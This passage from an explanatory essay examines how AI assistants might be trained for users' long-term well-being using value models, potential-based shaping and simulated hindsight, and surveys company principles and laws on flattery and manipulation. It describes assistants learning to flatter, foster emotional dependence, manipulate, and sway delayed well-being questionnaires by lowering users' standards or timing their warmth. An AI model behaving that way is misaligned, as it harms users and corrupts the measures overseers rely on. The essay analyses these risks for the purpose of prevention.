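Even with the right weight, a score that arrives after a month is hard to learn from. Maya may have had thirty conversations with the assistant by then, and developers can't tell from one number which reply made the difference. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that it pushes developers to train on plentiful, immediate signals, even when these are poor stand-ins for what they want. They propose three better signals, in order of increasing cost, as part of their argument that users should have at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being.

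The easiest measure to use is a set of markers that a judge can score on a single reply. Psychological research would suggest which features of a reply tend to go with later well-being. Anderson and colleagues mention helping someone live with uncertainty instead of settling the matter too soon, inviting them to take another person's perspective, and keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Asking "What do you think your sister would say happened?" would score well on perspective-taking, but an assistant could learn to add that question to every reply, including replies to people whose sisters have been cruel to them. Anderson and colleagues accept that somebody must first check the markers against outcomes that matter. The best check would be to vary a marker at random and see whether the people who received it fared better.

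Developers could also get a signal from a value model, though this takes more resources. The model would predict a user's later well-being from part of a conversation. Developers would train it on old conversations for which they have users' follow-up answers. It could then score each new reply immediately by how much the reply raises or lowers the predicted well-being.

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the assistant's advice improved more than people who did not. A value model trained on those conversations might learn that compliance predicts well-being and reward the assistant for getting people to comply. But the people who followed advice may already have been more ready to change, and those who followed advice about a hobby improved at least as much. The model would need conversations in which the assistant's responses were randomized. Otherwise, it may learn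 to predict which people do well rather than what helps them.

The most expensive signal is a comparison of whole trajectories. Developers would collect complete conversations, or series of them, along with what happened afterwards, and train the assistant towards those that ended with less regret or greater clarity. In the example Anderson and colleagues give, a conversation that leaves a person saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner" would be ranked lower. Developers don't have to decide which reply led to the outcome, because they compare the trajectories as a whole.

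It requires two outcomes to compare, but Maya can live through only one version of the month. The other outcome has to come from someone else, whose month may go differently for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a more forgiving sister. If people are randomly assigned to assistants, these differences average out over many pairs, but any single pair may favor the worse assistant.

Anderson and colleagues would not train AI on any of these signals alone. They want helpfulness, support, truthfulness and users' control over their own choices to be separate targets, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement, escalation and manipulation. In their paper, they argue for a research programme but report no experiments with any of the three signals.

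### Paying for progress along the way

Potential-based shaping is a way of turning one late reward into many early ones. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that estimates how promising each situation is. Whenever an action leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′, the system receives

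*r* + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *γ* the discount factor. The system gains when its prospects improve and loses when they worsen.

The subtraction is essential. Ng and colleagues discuss an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. An assistant that received a bonus for every rise in Maya's mood, with no deduction for falls, could similarly learn to upset and soothe her in turn. With shaping, the deduction for upsetting her cancels the bonus for soothing her.

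Suppose the potential Φ is a value model's prediction of Maya's mood at the end of the month, and the only ordinary reward is her actual mood then. For simplicity, let *γ* be 1 and let Φ drop to zero once the month is over. Suppose also that the value model is badly wrong about the endorsing reply at first.

| Moment (invented predictions) | Candid: prediction | Candid: shaped reward | Endorsing: prediction | Endorsing: shaped reward |
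|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 50 | – | 50 | – |
| After the reply | 70 | +20 | 80 | +30 |
| After two weeks | 75 | +5 | 50 | −30 |
| End of the month | actual mood 75 | 75 − 75 = 0 | actual mood 45 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Total | | +25 | | −5 |

The totals differ by 30 points, the same as the difference in mood at the end of the month. Each prediction is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel except the starting value of 50, which is the same for both replies. Ng and colleagues proved in general that adding a shaping term of this form never changes which policy is best. The term can help the system find that policy sooner by indicating early on that the candid reply has improved the person's mood.

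This is also why shaping can't be used to choose the goal. If the isolating reply led to a steady mood of 80, its total would be +30, and shaping would help the assistant learn more quickly to isolate Maya. Anderson and colleagues likewise describe shaping as an aid to assigning credit that leaves someone else to specify the objective.

The guarantee also holds only if training counts the rewards through to the end. If training scored one reply at a time and used only the first shaped reward, the value model's mistake would make the endorsing reply win by 30 to 20, and the correction two weeks later would not change that reply's score. The errors would also fail to cancel if a developer skipped the real follow-up to save money and used the final prediction in place of Maya's mood.

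### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues avoid the wait in *RLHS* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". They start from the problem that a person rating advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser's own words influence the guess. If an assistant wrongly assures a shopper that a television has a feature they need, the shopper will rate the conversation highly because they expect to be happy with the television.

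In this method, a language model simulates what happens next. The shopper buys the television, takes it home, finds the feature missing, and only then gives a rating. Training uses that later rating, so a false promise is no longer rewarded if the simulation exposes it.

Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Assistants trained on ordinary feedback got higher ratings while their users' results got worse. Training on simulated hindsight served users better, and in a study with human participants, people who used these assistants were more satisfied with their choices and regretted them less often. The researchers also argue mathematically that the method can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world, because the rating then depends less on what the assistant told the user to expect.

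In the shopping experiments, the scenario itself fixed whether the television had the feature, so the simulation could reveal the truth. No such record exists of how Maya's sister would respond to an apology. Suppose that after the candid reply Maya apologises, and that her mood a month later will be 85 if her sister accepts and 35 if she refuses. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, her expected mood is

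85*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 35 + 50*p*

At *p* = 0.8 this gives 75, as before. The endorsing reply scores 45, so the candid one wins whenever *p* is above 0.2, even if the simulator is far too pessimistic about the sister. The margin would be much smaller if the evening also counted. With *w* at 0.4, the endorsing reply scores 61, and the candid reply needs a later mood above 68, or *p* above about 0.67, to beat it. A simulator that learned about families from melodrama might put *p* lower than that, and the assistant would then learn to flatter because apologies go badly in those stories.

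Simulated hindsight therefore suits advice whose results depend on facts the developer can write into a scenario. Before using it for advice about quarrels or grief, the developer would need evidence from real follow-ups that the simulated months resemble real ones.

### Noise, silence and delay

Critics object that follow-ups are too noisy to train on. In the month after the quarrel, Maya may also change jobs, fall ill or fall in love, and any of these could affect her mood more than the assistant's reply did. With enough people, a developer could still detect a difference between two versions of an assistant. A standard rule of thumb puts the number needed per version at about 16/*d*², where *d* is the difference between their average outcomes in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.20, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, takes about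 400 people per version. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage either. But comparing versions shows which assistant to release, while training requires knowing which replies to reinforce, and the noise is far worse for individual replies. A reward model can reduce that noise by averaging over many similar conversations, if enough of them have follow-up answers and the errors are not all in the same direction.

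Missing answers inflate the average if unhappy people are less likely to reply. Suppose that after a month half of an assistant's users have a well-being score of 70 and half have a score of 30, so the true average is 50. If 90% of the contented users answer the questionnaire and 50% of the unhappy ones do, the measured average is about 56. If the unhappy users become so disillusioned that only 10% of them answer, the measured average rises to 66, and the assistant earns a higher reward even though nobody's well-being has improved.

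The trials paid people to take part, and drop-out was modest. About 5% of participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues did not return for the follow-up, and about 16% of those with an assistant in the three-week sycophancy trial did not finish every session. Ordinary users have less reason to answer, and a developer could not assume that those who don't reply resemble those who do. It could pay a random sample of the users who didn't reply to answer, and use their answers to correct the average.

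Follow-ups also intrude on people's privacy. To use Maya's answers, the developer has to link them to what she said about the quarrel, including things about her sister, who hasn't consented. Anderson and colleagues therefore want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They add that companies already shape people's lives over the long run by optimising for engagement and return visits without checking how this affects users. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral, but relying on volunteers is still a problem because they may be unusually trusting or unusually well.

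Monthly feedback allows at most twelve rounds of learning a year, while a thumbs-up arrives in seconds. Value models and markers shorten the wait, but they are based on data from people who talked with an earlier assistant. Once training has changed how the assistant talks, its conversations may no longer resemble those used to train the value model. The developer then has to collect new follow-ups and wait again. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups first to evaluate assistants, and as a training signal only after validation. This order would also let a developer check with little effort whether anything an assistant does affects the questionnaire's results.

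### Could a system learn to sway the later answer?

By the time Maya answers a delayed questionnaire, the assistant has had a month to influence her. Rewarding the assistant according to her answers is therefore similar to using the final objective, which favoured the isolating reply.

An assistant could raise Maya's questionnaire score without ever mentioning the questionnaire. It could lower her standards, remind her each evening how far she has come, or make her fond enough of the assistant to want to give a good report. The sycophancy trial offers some evidence that chatbots can change people's standards, since participants' satisfaction with other people fell although the time they spent with them did not. That change lowered the satisfaction score, but training that rewarded higher scores would favor changes that raise it.

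The danger grows if the assistant remembers past conversations and can tell when the follow-up is due, because it could be especially warm the day before. An outside organisation could prevent this by sending the questions at random times. Random timing would not correct for a change in Maya's standards, which would affect her answers whenever she was asked.

Answers to questions about events are harder to sway than answers to questions about feelings. For example, whether Maya has spoken to her sister this month does not depend on how she has learned to see the quarrel. But an assistant rewarded for reconciliation might press her to make peace with someone who mistreats her, so the developer would need other measures as well. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise.

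A developer can also keep some measures out of the reward and use them only as a check. If Maya and people like her report more satisfaction while their friendships dwindle, that suggests the assistant has changed what they report more than it has improved their lives. The check works only while these measures don't influence training or the company's choice of which version of the assistant to release.

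## Who sets the objective, and what limits apply today?

The company that trains Maya's assistant decides whether her mood, her return visits or her friendships count in training or in choosing a version to release. Maya has no say in this decision, which the company makes within whatever limits the law sets. Several companies have published what they want from their assistants, but a published aim may differ from what training rewards, and both may differ from how the assistant behaves when tested.

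### What the companies say they want

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025, a few months after it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. In it, the company says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that in many cases, less time in the product is "a sign it worked", and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

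OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return because they depend on an assistant. OpenAI does not say in the statement whether return visits are part of any training reward, but they can affect what it releases even if they are not, as they did when it decided to launch the flattering version.

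OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec, a public document that it revises every few months. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

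In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI committed not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these "red lines" unchanged in the update. The 2025 version also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

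Those rules govern what the model does, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment about training. The company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is close to a limit on the objective itself, although OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety risk. In October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages replies, like the one to Maya, that are likely to isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the assistant. It also trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports.

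Anthropic's equivalent for its assistant, Claude, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which calls for attention to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

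The constitution defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", in line with the first philosophical account described earlier. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant, but it doesn't allow white lies. When someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the grief reflects how much they cared. This comforts the person without false endorsement, and Maya's candid reply could take the same form.

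Google treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. The addition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. An assistant that tells millions of people they were right in family quarrels could stay well below that threshold.

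The Hume Initiative, a non-profit linked to Hume AI, comes closest to addressing rewards based on emotion. Its guidelines warn that a system which reads people's emotions while pursuing someone else's goal, such as purchases or engagement, can learn to exploit those emotions. They therefore call for developers to treat emotional behaviour as an end in itself, and to use measures of well-being to decide whether to increase laughter or reduce anger. This would rule out using Maya's sadness to predict when she will buy something. It offers less protection against flattery, because a company that rewards its system for improving her mood for its own sake is already treating the feeling as an end. Protection against flattery therefore depends on the measure of well-being, which somebody still has to choose.

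### Principles, training and tests

| Organisation | Stated principle | Training signal | Tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benefit users, and don't foster exclusive attachment | Partly documented: several rewards, including thumbs ratings in April 2025, with unpublished weights | Documented for compliance with its rules, including those on emotional reliance |
| Anthropic | Serve long-term well-being without paternalism | Partly documented: the constitution helps to produce training examples and rank replies | Documented for sycophancy in real conversations |
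| Google | Guard against manipulation that causes severe harm at scale | Outside the framework's scope | The framework calls for tests of capability, not of everyday flattery |
| Hume Initiative | Treat emotion as an end, guided by well-being | None, since these are guidelines for other developers | None attached to the guidelines |

The principles are much better documented than the rewards. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data and rank responses. Outsiders therefore know that it influences the reward, but not how much weight it gets relative to users' approval when the two conflict. The same is true of OpenAI's Model Spec.

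OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always follow its Model Spec. It usually writes the document up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the document, or teach it the right replies for the wrong reasons, which leads it to behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios to track this gap and reports broad improvement over time.

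OpenAI's automated tests rated its October 2025 model as following the rules on emotional reliance in 97% of difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. These tests score the replies and don't measure whether users became less isolated. Similarly, Anthropic's figures on sycophancy don't cover what happened to people's relationships afterwards.

Flattery has also persisted despite promises to remove it. On the day OpenAI published the new Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 for free users, subscribers to its cheapest paid plan and people who had not signed in. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that the update was meant to make replies more concise and cut "overly flattering language". OpenAI did not change the main GPT-6 model for subscribers on the two more expensive plans.

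### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only when all of the following are true:

1. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to.
2. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
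3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, and has the same threshold of significant harm. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

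The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm, and even if the harm builds up over time. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they succeed in gaming human feedback. The ban can therefore apply to tactics nobody designed, such as those Williams and colleagues' models learned from simulated users.

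The harm threshold still excludes most of the cases a designer would want to prevent. A curiosity hook that briefly delays a goodbye does far too little harm to meet it. If the endorsing reply led Maya not to call her sister, a regulator would have to show that their estrangement was a significant harm and that the assistant caused it. The list of protected vulnerabilities doesn't mention loneliness or grief, so a regulator would have to use the general ban against a company that exploited them.

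American states have written narrower rules for companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also remind users at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue.

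An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes slot machines hard to leave. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The version that passed would allow a chatbot to tell Maya that only it understands her, as long as it had disclosed that it was not human.

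China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It would also bar them from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and emotional companionship services could not obstruct users who want to leave.

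| Rule | Does it limit the objective? | Does it limit behaviour? | Role of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies since February 2025) | No, apart from an aim of distorting behaviour | Yes: manipulative, deceptive and exploitative techniques | Significant harm must occur or be likely |
| New York (in force since November 2025) | No | Yes: disclosure and a crisis protocol | Focuses on suicide and self-harm |
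| California (in force since January 2026) | No | Yes: disclosure, a crisis protocol and extra duties towards minors | Focuses on self-harm, and injury allows a lawsuit |
| China (draft of December 2025) | Yes: certain design goals | Yes: exits, reminders and emotional traps | Not needed for the rule on design goals |

A limit on the objective can apply before anyone is hurt, but it is hard to enforce. A company could truthfully say it never set out to make people dependent, yet reward its AI for raising a mood score that rises with dependence. A regulator would need to examine the reward and test what behaviour it favours. Rules about behaviour are easier to check, because an inspector can repeat the farewell test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps. But a system that is still rewarded for increasing reliance may find another tactic that the rule doesn't cover.

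### Who may overrule Maya?

Stricter limits on what an assistant may do to please people raise the question of who decides what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues argue for training on long-term well-being but describe the opposing view as credible. Training on present preferences has produced assistants that most people find usable and pleasant. An assistant that put users' long-term good first might seem intrusive or moralising, and people might stop using it. Users who complained about flattery also complained when a later model seemed cold.

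The case for following a user's present preferences rests on knowledge and power as well as comfort. Maya has known her sister all her life, and the assistant has spent ten minutes hearing one side of one quarrel. A friend who misjudges what Maya needs affects only her, but a company that does so repeats the mistake with everyone who asks a similar question. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

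Anderson and colleagues answer that the people we trust with hard problems don't simply please us. A therapist doesn't accept every story a client brings, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea. Training on approval also isn't neutral between Maya's different interests. It puts how she feels tonight ahead of how she will feel next month, so a company that trains this way is also choosing for her, only less visibly.

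The argument from present preferences is a strong objection to an assistant that secretly overrides people, but a weaker defence of flattery. Maya asked whether she was wrong. If she wanted to know, the endorsing reply does not satisfy her present preferences, however much she enjoys it.

The new Model Spec takes a position between the two sides. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against optimising for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

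### Letting people choose

Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary assistant as it is and add a mode that people can choose, trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would also pick a role for the assistant:

- A concierge does what they ask, such as drafting Maya's angry message to her sister.
- A collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and might set out how each sister sees the quarrel.
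- A coach challenges them, and might ask what Maya would change about her own part in it.

The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

Anderson and colleagues want the balance between training targets to depend on the chosen role. In the earlier weighted average of Maya's mood that evening and a month later, a concierge might give the evening a weight of 0.8 and a coach 0.2. The endorsing reply then scores higher in concierge mode (77 to 55), and the candid reply scores higher in coach mode (70 to 53). Maya chooses the role, but the company sets the weights, so Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises. They also want outsiders to audit the defaults and labels, which can steer people too.

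They think relabelling a single model would not be enough. If training still rewards approval, instructions to act as a coach will keep conflicting with what the model has learned.

Many of the people who most need such a mode may never choose it. Most participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues started using chatbots for work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One realised this only when a conversation became upsetting. A menu shown when someone first opens the app would come too early for these users. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant could notice repeated requests for reassurance, point out the pattern and offer a different mode. That would reach more people, but the assistant would have to monitor them.

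Distress complicates the choice further. Maya might choose a coach on a calm Sunday and switch to a concierge on the night of the quarrel. If the assistant switches at once, the coach mode won't protect her when she needs it. If it refuses, it holds her to a decision she has withdrawn. Delaying the switch, or asking her once whether she wants to change the setting for good, would respect both choices better than either extreme.

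Some limits could apply in every mode. Under Claude's constitution, Maya can ask the assistant to play a friend who takes her side, because both of them know it is a performance, but the assistant can't sincerely assure her of something it believes is false. OpenAI makes truthfulness a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, so an assistant should not start agreeing with her because she seems to want it.

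Consent also means less when people have few alternatives. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. The researchers call continued use in such circumstances a constrained choice, and argue that responsibility should fall on the companies' designs and incentives. Participants also valued the support, which was immediate, cheap and free of judgement. Taking it away would leave some of them without any, which is a reason to restrict what companies reward before restricting who may use the product.

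Children are the clearest case for overriding present preferences, since few people think a parent should grant every request for sweets. OpenAI applies additional rules to users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The Chinese draft would require minors to have a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion.

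A second California bill, Assembly Bill 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety, which would have covered flattery. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all. The extra duties in the law that Newsom did sign apply only when an operator knows that the user is a minor, so they don't protect a fourteen-year-old whom the operator takes for an adult.
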